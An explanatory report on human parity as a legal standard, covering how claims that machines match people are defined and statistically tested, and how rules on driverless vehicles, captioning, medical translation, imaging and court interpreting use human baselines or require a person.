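# Human parity as a legal standard, and how claims of parity are tested

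## What a human parity rule is and how parity is defined

Human parity means that a machine performs a stated task at least as well as a stated group of people. A human parity rule is a law that lets a machine replace a person if it meets that standard. In Britain, for example, the government will have to authorise a driverless car before it may carry people on the roads with nobody watching the traffic. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write principles meant to ensure that the safety of such cars is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

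Other laws require a person however well the machine performs. A US federal health regulation, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations), allows health programs to use machine translation. But a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. Under a human-review rule like this one, even a system that outperformed every human translator would need the same check. Officials might rewrite the rule in response to evidence of parity, but that evidence doesn't help anyone comply with it. Under a parity rule, whether the machine may do the job at all depends on the evidence, so it matters a great deal what "as well as people" means.

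### The five parts of a parity claim

A claim of human parity has five parts, and nobody can check a claim that leaves one of them out:

- the task, including the material and the information that the machine and the people had in front of them;
- the people compared, whose performance is the human baseline;
- the reference standard, meaning what counts as the right answer;
- the measure, meaning the figure that researchers compute from the right and wrong answers;
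- the accepted shortfall, meaning how far below the human baseline the machine may fall and still pass.

The medical study *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* uses all five. Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders, without knowing whether it came from one of two computer models or from the clinicians who had treated the patient. The task was drawing up the list. The treating clinicians were the people the models were compared with, and the reviewers' judgement was the reference standard. The measure was the number of items per visit that a reviewer disagreed with or found missing. The researchers set the accepted difference at one such item per visit. Because the figure is stated, a reader who thinks it is too high can dispute it.

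Published parity claims are often weaker in both the task tested and the people used for comparison. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review, finds that claims of software equalling doctors often rest on small reader studies (studies in which doctors and software interpret the same stored images) where the doctors lacked the earlier scans and clinical information they would normally have. The task in those studies therefore differs from the doctors' actual job. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises AI researchers for using whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, as the human baseline.

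### Sensitivity, specificity and word error rate

In medical imaging the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, gives the counts from a study by Cao and colleagues in which software and local radiologists faced 76 diseased and 3,629 healthy cases. For the software:

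sensitivity = 70 ÷ 76 = 92.1%

specificity = 3,431 ÷ 3,629 = 94.5%

The radiologists' sensitivity was 25 ÷ 76, or 32.9%, and their specificity was 3,604 ÷ 3,629, or 99.3%. The software's sensitivity was much higher, but the radiologists judged a larger share of all cases correctly (97.9% against 94.5%). Overall accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare, because a program that labelled every patient healthy would also score 97.9% here and would find no disease.

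The verdict also depends on the other parts. If the software were compared with specialists who found 74 of the 76 diseased cases, it would lose on sensitivity. If the reference standard were the local radiologists' own readings, the radiologists would score 100% by construction, and the software could at best tie with them, because every diseased case that it found and they missed would count as a false alarm. If the rule compared specificity and allowed a shortfall of five percentage points, the software, which is 4.8 points behind, would pass on these raw figures, but it would fail if the rule allowed only three.

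In one study of machine translation, the parity result depended on which sentences were tested. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the published ratings by the language in which each sentence was first written. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations averaged 0.185 on a standardised scale, and the system rated best overall averaged 0.042. On sentences first written in English, the ranking reversed, with the system averaging 0.434 and the human translations 0.252. Neither gap is precise, because each half contained only about 90 distinct sentences.

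For speech, the usual measure is word error rate: the words substituted, omitted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 200 words and the transcript has six substitutions, three omissions and one insertion, then:

word error rate = (6 + 3 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%

Lower is better. The rate can exceed 100%, since a transcriber can insert any number of words that nobody said.

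### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A study tests a sample of cases, so the difference it measures between machine and people is an estimate. Statisticians report it with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that the data leave plausible. The vocabulary for judging such intervals comes from drug trials, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft, defines the terms by where the interval lies. With a machine in place of the new drug and people in place of the old one, and with higher scores better, the definitions are these:

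- Superiority: the whole interval lies above zero.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ (delta) is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that the study will accept, fixed in advance.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Four invented machines show how the verdicts come apart when the margin is five percentage points.

| Machine | Interval for machine minus human, in points | Significant difference? | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
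|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 to +4 | no | no | no | no |
| B | −3 to +2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | −4 to −1 | yes, worse | no | yes | yes |
| D | +1 to +7 | yes, better | yes | yes | no |

Machine D fails the equivalence test only because it may be too good, and no parity rule would fail a machine for that. Non-inferiority is therefore the closest statistical match to a legal phrase like "equivalent to, or higher than", even though the phrase contains the word "equivalent". Machine C is almost certainly worse than the people, but it still passes because somebody decided beforehand that a loss of up to five points was tolerable.

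A parity claim therefore depends heavily on the choice of margin. The European Medicines Agency wants the margin to be based on what loss would matter to patients, and it rejects choosing one because a trial of affordable size could meet it. Nor may a company plan for a wider margin on the ground that its drug will probably have other advantages, such as convenience. By the same reasoning, a captioning program's low price would be weighed openly against any loss of accuracy at the end, and would not justify a looser accuracy test at the start. Drug researchers can also compare a margin with the old drug's advantage over a placebo. Other fields lack this reference point, and it is hard to say, for example, what the placebo for a driver would be. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) lists the difficulty of setting margins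 this way among the particular problems of trials outside drug research.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

Hassan and colleagues used a different definition, under which a machine reaches human parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores of its translations and those of human translations. They cautioned that their result held for one test set and would not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages, and that a machine at parity could still make errors. But machine A from the table, which may be 12 points worse than people, meets this definition along with machine B, which is at most three points worse.

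This happens easily in small tests. Suppose a doctor and a program read the same 20 scans. The doctor gets 18 right. The program gets 14 right, misreading the two that the doctor misread and four more. Only those four scans bear on which reader is better. If the two were equally good, each of the four would be as likely to be misread by the doctor as by the program, and the chance that the same reader would misread all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when that chance is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. With five such scans the chance is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031. So on 20 scans, a program that gets five fewer right than the doctor, a gap of 25 percentage points, can never differ "significantly" from the doctor.

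Under a definition like the one in the Microsoft study, a developer who tests less is more likely to achieve parity. Medical researchers have long made the same mistake of treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

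It still happens with software. The review of point-of-care imaging lists a study by Berg and colleagues in which the software detected 53 of 56 diseased cases and a radiologist detected all 56. The software also raised 148 false alarms among 702 healthy cases, compared with the radiologist's 90. The review labels the comparison "Noninferior (*P*=.10)", with no margin beside it. It names DeLong's test, which is ordinarily used to check whether two readers differ in their overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases. A P value of 0.10 from such a test means that the study did not establish a difference, but it does not show that any shortfall is small.

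Testing more cases makes a real difference easier to detect. When Graham and colleagues collected new ratings for the Microsoft system, about 110 rated documents per competitor produced a statistical tie with the human translators, and about 900 rated sentences produced a clear human win. But more cases are not enough if the judging is poor. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial which is bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a false success more likely in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial, though not in a superiority trial. The choice of raters can contribute to this problem. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which reassessed the same Microsoft claim, found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine. Anyone who wants to prove parity therefore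 has an incentive to use careless judges.

### Equal averages and unequal worst cases

The comparisons so far use averages, but two performers with the same average can make very different errors. In the ten-word sentence "The patient does not have any pain in the chest," a human transcriber who drops the opening "The" has a word error rate of 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. A program that drops "not" has the same error rate, but it records chest pain in a patient who has none.

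Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether this matters in practice. They had clinicians compare speech recognition transcripts of doctor-patient conversations with what was actually said, and label each discrepancy as having no, minimal or significant clinical impact. Word error rate correlated poorly with those labels, as did the other standard measures they tried. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, gives flipped negations and wrong numbers or units as typical examples of the errors that an average hides. It adds that such software, unlike a human scribe, can repeat a mistake quickly and at scale, in well-formatted text that gives readers no reason to suspect an error.

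Rare errors are also hard to catch in testing. If a program makes a grave error once in every 1,000 cases, the chance that a test of 100 cases contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If people made that error a tenth as often, a human baseline measured on the same 100 cases would probably contain none either, so the test would probably miss the difference.

Averages can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving would injure 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 70, far better than parity, but injuries to cyclists would rise by half. Under the British government's draft safety principles, published in *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase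 in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not put a number on "disproportionate", so the minister would have to judge whether a fleet like this one passes.

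## What the law requires in driving, captioning, translation and medical imaging

Few laws use the word "parity". The rules on driving, captions, translation and medical imaging use phrases such as "careful and competent", "functionally equivalent" and "qualified human translator", and these phrases determine how much evidence of parity matters. Human performance enters the rules in four ways:

- The law names a human performer as the standard. British and UN rules on automated driving do this.
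- The law sets one minimum for a service, and people and machines must both meet it. US rules on telephone captions for people with hearing loss work this way.
- Human performance appears in the studies that a company submits before it may sell a product, as with US approval of software that reads medical images.
- The law requires a qualified person however well the machine performs. US rules on medical translation, mammograms and court interpreting are of this kind.

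A law is strictly a parity rule only if it sets human performance as the standard. A law that sets the same minimum for people and machines can also let a machine replace a person, but the machine may be better or worse than the people it replaces.

### Driving: the careful human driver as the standard

Section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". "Safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The result can depend on location and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

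The comparison with human drivers appears only in section 2, which covers the transport secretary's statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for the safety level of careful and competent drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain than there would have been without the authorised vehicles. Section 1 requires the minister to have "particular regard" to the statement when deciding whether a particular vehicle can travel safely, but the statement does not dictate the decision. Even a developer whose car outperformed careful drivers in every test would have no automatic right to put it on the road, because section 3 provides only that the minister "may" authorise it.

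Total injuries could rise even if every driverless car met the human standard. If a driverless fleet were exactly as safe per mile as careful drivers, but so cheap that many people stopped taking the train, there would be more cars on the road.

Section 38 applies the standard after authorisation as well. The minister must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, including whether they meet the principles, and must publish a report for every 12 months after the first authorisation. Under section 8, the minister may also suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, "were an individual in control of it". One infraction is enough to give the minister this power, even if the fleet as a whole breaks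 the law less often than people do.

The government published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* in June 2026. The draft sets "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. It lists behaviours, such as responding to hazards and driving predictably, but gives no crash figure that a vehicle must beat. The transport department left out a number mainly because British trials will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, and because crash statistics arrive only after the minister has had to decide. In September, ITS UK, a membership body for the transport technology industry, supported the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

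Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. In August 2026, the government's legislation website still marked section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* as prospective, meaning not in force. Even once it is in force, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles. The Department for Transport expects to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

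In the meantime, companies can apply for a permit to run a driverless taxi or bus service. Part 5 of the Act, which allows these permits, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). No fully driverless passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe when the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) came out in October. In London, the national government grants the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The Assembly's transport committee wants Transport for London to consider congestion, disabled access, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services as well as safe driving. A taxi driver also helps frail passengers into the car and notices when somebody falls ill, so a machine could drive as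 well as a person without doing the whole job as well.

#### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while the system is switched on. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that such a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

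The British consultation paper quotes the draft regulation as introducing this standard "as a general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is a proposal, would leave much of the standard's content to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is and how it applies the concept. It could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance would not presume any approach to be better.

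Other requirements in the UN texts don't depend on a human comparison. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this is stricter than parity, because competent and careful people occasionally cause collisions. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report critical events after launch. The framework assumes that the software will not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road. This matters for any parity claim, because software that changed in this way would no longer be the system the manufacturer tested.

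The two texts differ in legal force. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Regulators in member countries must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a shared technical standard, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

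Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving governments six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force at about a month after the June vote, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

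#### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without prior approval. Sidley reported that no federal regulation covered automated driving systems in March 2026, and thought the United States would "almost certainly" not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and "competent and careful" is neither specific nor objective without a defined test.

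The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

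State rules tend not to require a comparison with human drivers. Texas, for example, requires a driverless vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic law, to carry a recording device, and to be registered and insured. A company can meet these conditions without evidence of how well people drive. The rules are still changing, especially for trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to commercial use.

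China has drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving. Once in force, it would bind manufacturers there directly, unlike Global Technical Regulation 26.

#### The case for a human standard

The main argument for setting a human standard is that it allows an imperfect machine to replace a more dangerous driver. If the law required that driverless cars never crash, people would keep dying in crashes that a good but imperfect system would have avoided. The British government argues similarly against requiring more than careful and competent driving. It expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits, and adds that nobody has defined the higher standard.

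The same complaint applies to some extent to the standard the government chose. A developer can't look up how safe a careful and competent driver is, so it can't be certain in advance that its evidence will be enough. In exchange, the standard doesn't depend on any particular technology, and most people can roughly understand it.

When a vehicle drives itself, the police have no driver to prosecute, so the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This entity, likely to be a company, must be of good repute and good financial standing, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The minister can fine it or order it to compensate road users.

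### Telephone captions: one minimum for people and machines

Some Americans with hearing loss use a telephone service that captions what the other party says. A public fund pays the captioning companies by the minute. Until 2018, the service relied on people called communications assistants to produce the captions during the call. In the most automated version then approved, an assistant repeated the other party's words to a speech recognition program trained on the assistant's voice, then corrected the output when time allowed.

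In June 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that companies could caption calls with software alone, without a communications assistant. According to its summary in the Federal Register (2018), the FCC started from the statute, which defines relay services as services that let people with hearing or speech disabilities communicate "in a manner that is functionally equivalent" to ordinary voice service. This standard compares a captioned call with the telephone call of a person who hears well. A communications assistant is one way to meet it, and the definition gives assistants no special status. The ruling did not rest on a finding that software captioned as well as assistants did.

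The FCC argued that the statute is neutral about technology and requires the agency to encourage innovation. The existing definition of the captioning service did not specify how companies must generate captions, and the FCC had already approved speech recognition with an assistant's help. The agency therefore concluded that removing the assistant did not change the service's function, which was to turn a caller's speech into text.

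The FCC also argued that automatic captions could serve functional equivalence better in some respects. They could appear sooner, which makes a conversation more natural. No stranger would listen to the call, and a storm that closed a call centre would not interrupt the service. The agency also considered cost, because Congress had told it to provide relay services in the most efficient manner. Use of internet-based captioning had grown from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017. Companies' expenses in 2017 averaged about $1.23 a minute, mostly for labour.

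Automatic captioning qualifies for payment "if provided in compliance with applicable TRS mandatory minimum standards". These standards for telecommunications relay services (TRS) apply to services with and without assistants. A company that wants to offer automatic captions must apply for certification, support its claims about the technology with evidence, and explain how it will keep calls confidential. FCC staff can grant conditional certification and monitor the service's performance. The ruling did not require any company to automate, and users can still choose among companies that use different methods.

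Under a rule like this, the result depends on what the minimum standard requires. Suppose that communications assistants get 97% of words right and a program gets 91%. If the minimum is 90%, both pass, even though the program makes three times as many errors. If it is 98%, both fail, and so would a program that matched the assistants exactly. If the standard includes no precise accuracy requirement, the regulator must judge case by case.

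Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, objected that the agency should set standards before allowing automatic captioning. Her objection has some force, because the FCC allowed it in the same document that opened an inquiry into performance goals and metrics for the quality of the service. The majority argued that the existing minimum standards already protected users, and that automatic services would generate data the agency could use to develop better measures. That is a reasonable way to learn, but users with hearing loss bear the risk in the meantime, and people who can't hear the other party well will have trouble noticing that a caption is wrong. The FCC later had both automatic captions and the older kind tested.

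A common minimum standard for humans and machines has advantages over a parity rule. Nobody has to measure human performance before a machine can be used, and human services must meet the same standard. Companies also know what they must achieve, provided the regulator has written the standard clearly. A well-chosen minimum may benefit users by allowing a cheaper and faster service, even one that falls slightly short of the best people. If the minimum is vague, however, companies can switch to machines to save money, with little to stop quality from falling.

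### Medical imaging: human performance in the approval study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that interprets medical images as a medical device. Most of these programs reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The comparison is with that earlier device, which is often another program, and not with doctors. If the new program has the same intended use but different technology, the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the earlier device and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a new kind of product has low or moderate risk and there is nothing suitable to compare it with, the FDA can create a new category and set conditions for later products of the same kind.

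The federal regulation for software that marks suspicious areas on a scan requires evidence that the software improves the performance of the people reading the images. Companies typically supply a reader study in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. The doctors' performance without it is the human baseline.

Whether a program improves a doctor's performance is a separate question from whether it matches the doctor, and a program can do either without the other. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the program alone finds only 70, including ten that the doctor missed. If the doctor keeps the original findings and accepts the program's correct marks, the two together find 90, so the program has helped even though it is worse than the doctor. A program that found 95 cancers would not help if doctors ignored its advice.

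A clearance permits the company to sell the program for the use it described to the FDA, which is usually narrow. The regulation on software that marks suspicious areas describes such software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Another regulation, on software that alerts doctors to urgent scans, specifies that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so doctors still read the scans that the program did not flag. Such a clearance therefore does not prove that a hospital no longer needs radiologists. It also does not determine who may practise medicine, which is a matter for state licensing, or whether an insurer will pay.

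The FDA allows some programs to work without a doctor reading the image. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, for use in clinics without an eye specialist. The main trial set fixed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, measured against a reference standard from expert graders and additional imaging. The program met these targets, but they were not the measured scores of a group of doctors doing the same task, so the trial did not directly test human parity.

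The argument for approving products this way is that the evidence matches the use. An assistant is meant to help doctors, and a study of doctors using it tests this more directly than comparing the program with doctors. Patients can benefit from software that is not good enough to work alone, and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. The FDA can ask for stronger evidence for a program that works alone. But a company seeking clearance for an assistant has little reason to test whether its program could replace the doctor, so the FDA can clear hundreds of assistants without anyone having tested this.

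### Where the law requires a person anyway

Under the US regulation on language access in health care, a health program must offer a qualified interpreter when spoken communication requires interpretation. It must use a qualified translator for written translation, and a machine translation of important or difficult text "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". Consent forms and discharge instructions will usually need this review, but a notice about parking may not.

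Federal policy on language services has since moved towards automation. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance to implement President Trump's order making English the official language of the United States. It encouraged federal agencies to consider artificial intelligence and machine translation as cheaper ways of communicating with people who speak little English. But guidance can't amend a regulation, and the review requirement was still in the eCFR text of 20 July 2026. A hospital that relied on the guidance to drop its human reviewers would be breaking the health department's rule.

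Mammography has a stricter rule. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram at a certified facility. The regulations require that physician to be licensed and to meet standards for training and experience. To stay qualified, a physician must normally have read at least 960 mammography examinations in the previous 24 months. The FDA has cleared software that can mark suspicious areas and provide an assessment, but the physician must still read the images. The FDA administers the mammography rules as well as device clearances, but Congress would have to remove the requirement for a physician because it is in the Act.

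The Court Interpreters Act requires a federal judge to use "the most available certified interpreter" when a party or witness in a case brought by the government knows too little English to follow the proceedings or communicate. If no certified interpreter is reasonably available, the judge may use an "otherwise qualified interpreter". The Act provides for certifying people by examination and has no procedure for certifying a computer program.

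The law on federal court transcripts leaves more room for technology. Courts may record proceedings "by shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method", subject to the judiciary's regulations and the judge's approval. Speech recognition could therefore write the first draft, but a transcript is presumed correct only if "the reporter or other individual designated to produce the record" has certified it.

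State legislators have begun to reconsider such rules. A bill introduced in Wisconsin in 2025 proposed letting courts use artificial intelligence or other machine-assisted translation in place of an interpreter. It did not require evidence that the software interpreted as well as a certified person. A state that passed such a bill would go from requiring a person to leaving the choice to the court, without adopting a parity rule.

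### Arguments for requiring a person even at parity

The best argument for a law that requires a person, even when a machine performs as well as qualified people, is that a person checking the machine's work can produce a better result than either would alone. Suppose that translators and a program each leave a serious mistake in four out of every 100 medical documents. If a reviewer catches three of the program's four mistakes, only one reaches a patient.

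But the same argument would support having a second translator review the first translator's work, since that would also catch mistakes, and the health regulation doesn't require it. The regulation therefore holds software that translates as well as people do to a higher standard than people. One possible justification is that a program's mistakes spread further. A translator who misunderstands a drug instruction affects only that translator's documents, whereas a program with the same misunderstanding may repeat it in every hospital that uses it. Whether this justifies reviewing each important document, or only checking samples regularly, depends on how often such mistakes occur and how quickly anyone would find them.

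A second argument for requiring a person is accountability. A patient can sue a physician, a licensing board can discipline one, and a judge can ask an interpreter to explain a choice of word. An interpreter can also interrupt to say that a question was ambiguous. Not all of these benefits require a person to do the work. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, keeps somebody answerable by making a company responsible for the vehicle. Accountability is a stronger reason for a human reviewer where the affected person needs an explanation or correction on the spot, as in a courtroom, than where compensation afterwards would be enough.

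A rule that requires a person is also easy to apply. A hospital can check a translator's qualifications in a few minutes. To apply a parity rule, it would have to judge whether a study covered its languages, its kinds of document and the current version of its software, and judge again after any substantial update. Small clinics and courts are poorly equipped to do this. A regulator could do it for them, as the minister will for vehicles in Britain, but somebody would have to pay for the tests, and there might never be enough money to test rarely spoken languages.

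If software read most mammograms, fewer physicians would read the 960 examinations they need every two years to stay qualified. A country might then lose the expertise to notice when a program was failing. This is a reason to keep some physicians in practice, though it does not show that a physician must read every mammogram.

The strongest objections to requiring a person concern cost and access. Qualified people are expensive, and for some languages or in some places there may be none available when a patient needs one. The patient's real alternative to a machine translation may then be a document in a language they can't read. For speech, the health regulation allows staff to rely temporarily on an unqualified adult, or even a child, in an emergency that threatens somebody's safety when no qualified interpreter is immediately available. It has no matching exception for important written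 text, so even in such an emergency a hospital may not give the patient an unreviewed machine translation of instructions that a child would be allowed to interpret aloud.

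## Which humans the machine must match

Suppose a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays finds 88 of every 100 fractures and raises no more false alarms than doctors do. Whether it has reached human parity depends on which people the regulator compares it with. The figures below are invented and describe a hospital that relies on a junior doctor at night.

| Human baseline | Fractures found out of 100 | Does the program match it? |
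|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because no reader is available | 0 | yes |
| The junior doctor who reads the X-rays now | 80 | yes |
| The average of all doctors who read such X-rays | 85 | yes |
| The average qualified radiologist | 90 | no |
| The same radiologist, if never tired or interrupted | 93 | no |
| Three radiologists reading together | 95 | no |
| The best specialist in the country | 97 | no |

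Comparing the program with the junior doctor it would replace shows whether this hospital's patients would gain. But it also rewards the hospital for neglecting its night service, because the worse the service is, the easier the test is to pass. A single hospital has little influence over the national average, but a program that beats that average could still replace a much better doctor.

Comparing a machine with qualified professionals relies on the law's existing judgement about who is fit to do the work, but a qualification is only a minimum. A 17-year-old who has just passed the driving test is a qualified driver, and drivers aged 17 to 24 are involved in a fifth of British collisions, according to evidence in the government's summary of its 2025 call for evidence, *Automated vehicles*. At the other extreme, few patients see the best specialist or a panel of three. If a regulator required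 programs to match them, it would often keep out a program that was better than the care people actually get.

Researchers sometimes compare machines with people who are not yet qualified. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), a study of small language models, used 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, as its human baseline. Six students answered each of the 1,737 questions in a psychiatry test, and the baseline score was the share who chose the right answer, averaged over the whole test. The paper states this openly, but a reader who sees only the words "human baseline" may assume it refers to psychiatrists.

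The same kind of data can be used to calculate an average score or a panel's score. If four of the six students chose the right answer on each question, the average student would score 67%, but a panel that went with the majority would score 100%. A model that scored 85% would beat the average student but lose to the panel.

No one is tireless, so researchers who want to test a machine against a tireless person have to simulate one on a computer or exclude the results of tired people. Where no person is available, any program that does more good than harm is an improvement. Comparing the program with having no help is fair to a patient who would otherwise get no translation, but it is less fair on the road. A mediocre driverless taxi may help someone who can't drive and has no bus, but the cyclist it overtakes bears some of the risk without benefiting from the trip.

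Readers can only judge a human baseline if they know who was in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. A developer that calls the baseline "expert" must name the field of expertise. Developers must also report important differences between the test the people took and the test the model took. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another reference point. These requirements would suit a parity claim about captions or X-rays equally well.

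### The Law Commissions' three options

British officials have argued about the baseline for driving in more detail than regulators in most fields. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards for self-driving vehicles before publishing their joint report in 2022. They listed the options in descending order of safety:

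- Option A: as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Option B: as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident.
- Option C: safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Of 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 wanted a variation on these or something else.

Supporters of the average driver standard liked that developers could calculate and reach the target. Mobileye, a driving technology company, put the human average at one accident every 50,000 hours, which it called a back-of-the-envelope figure from American statistics. Supporters of the competent and careful driver standard, including several insurers, thought the public would expect more than a slight improvement on the average. ITS UK, which has since supported the government's draft principles, preferred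 the fault-accident test (Option B) at the time. It expected that courts would otherwise have to work out what a careful driver would have done, and thought fault was more practical. The weakness of the fault-accident test is that a careless driver can, by luck, go for years without causing an accident.

Several respondents wanted a different comparison. Some argued that a driverless bus should have to match other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and that a car on a motorway should have to match motorway driving, which is safer per mile than on other roads. Both comparisons are versions of the displaced-worker baseline. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, proposed a competent person driving a car with the most advanced driver assistance on sale. Cycling UK wanted a vehicle never to do anything that a learner would lose points for in a driving test.

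The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and that ministers should make it. They recommended that the minister publish a measurable standard before authorising any vehicle. They accepted that regulators would struggle to measure safety against this standard beforehand, and expected it to matter mainly once vehicles were on the road.

The government then proposed Option A and consulted on it with an open-ended question. Officials found only 66 responses clear enough to classify. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that they classified 56% of these as favourable, 39% as unfavourable and 5% as neutral. Support among organisations was 73%, which implies that only about a third of the individuals who replied were in favour. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some wanted a stricter one, and some had understood it to be less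 strict than the government intended.

### What people think "careful and competent" means

That misunderstanding was one reason for the workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held two workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers, in each of Leicester (a large city), Stirling (a small city) and Acle (a village in rural Norfolk). The 84 participants discussed road safety, watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and sorted cards describing driving scenarios and kinds of evidence. They also answered surveys before and after the workshops.

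Most participants described careful and competent driving as behaviour such as anticipating hazards, leaving space for cyclists and keeping to the rules, and few thought of it as a crash rate. They disagreed about how many people drive this way. Most of the drivers thought the majority of British drivers did, but nobody in the Leicester non-drivers' group agreed. In Stirling, one non-driver estimated that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the phrase should mean the top 5%. Many found the phrase vague. One participant called it "quite woolly", and others proposed replacing "careful" with "safe" or adding "considerate".

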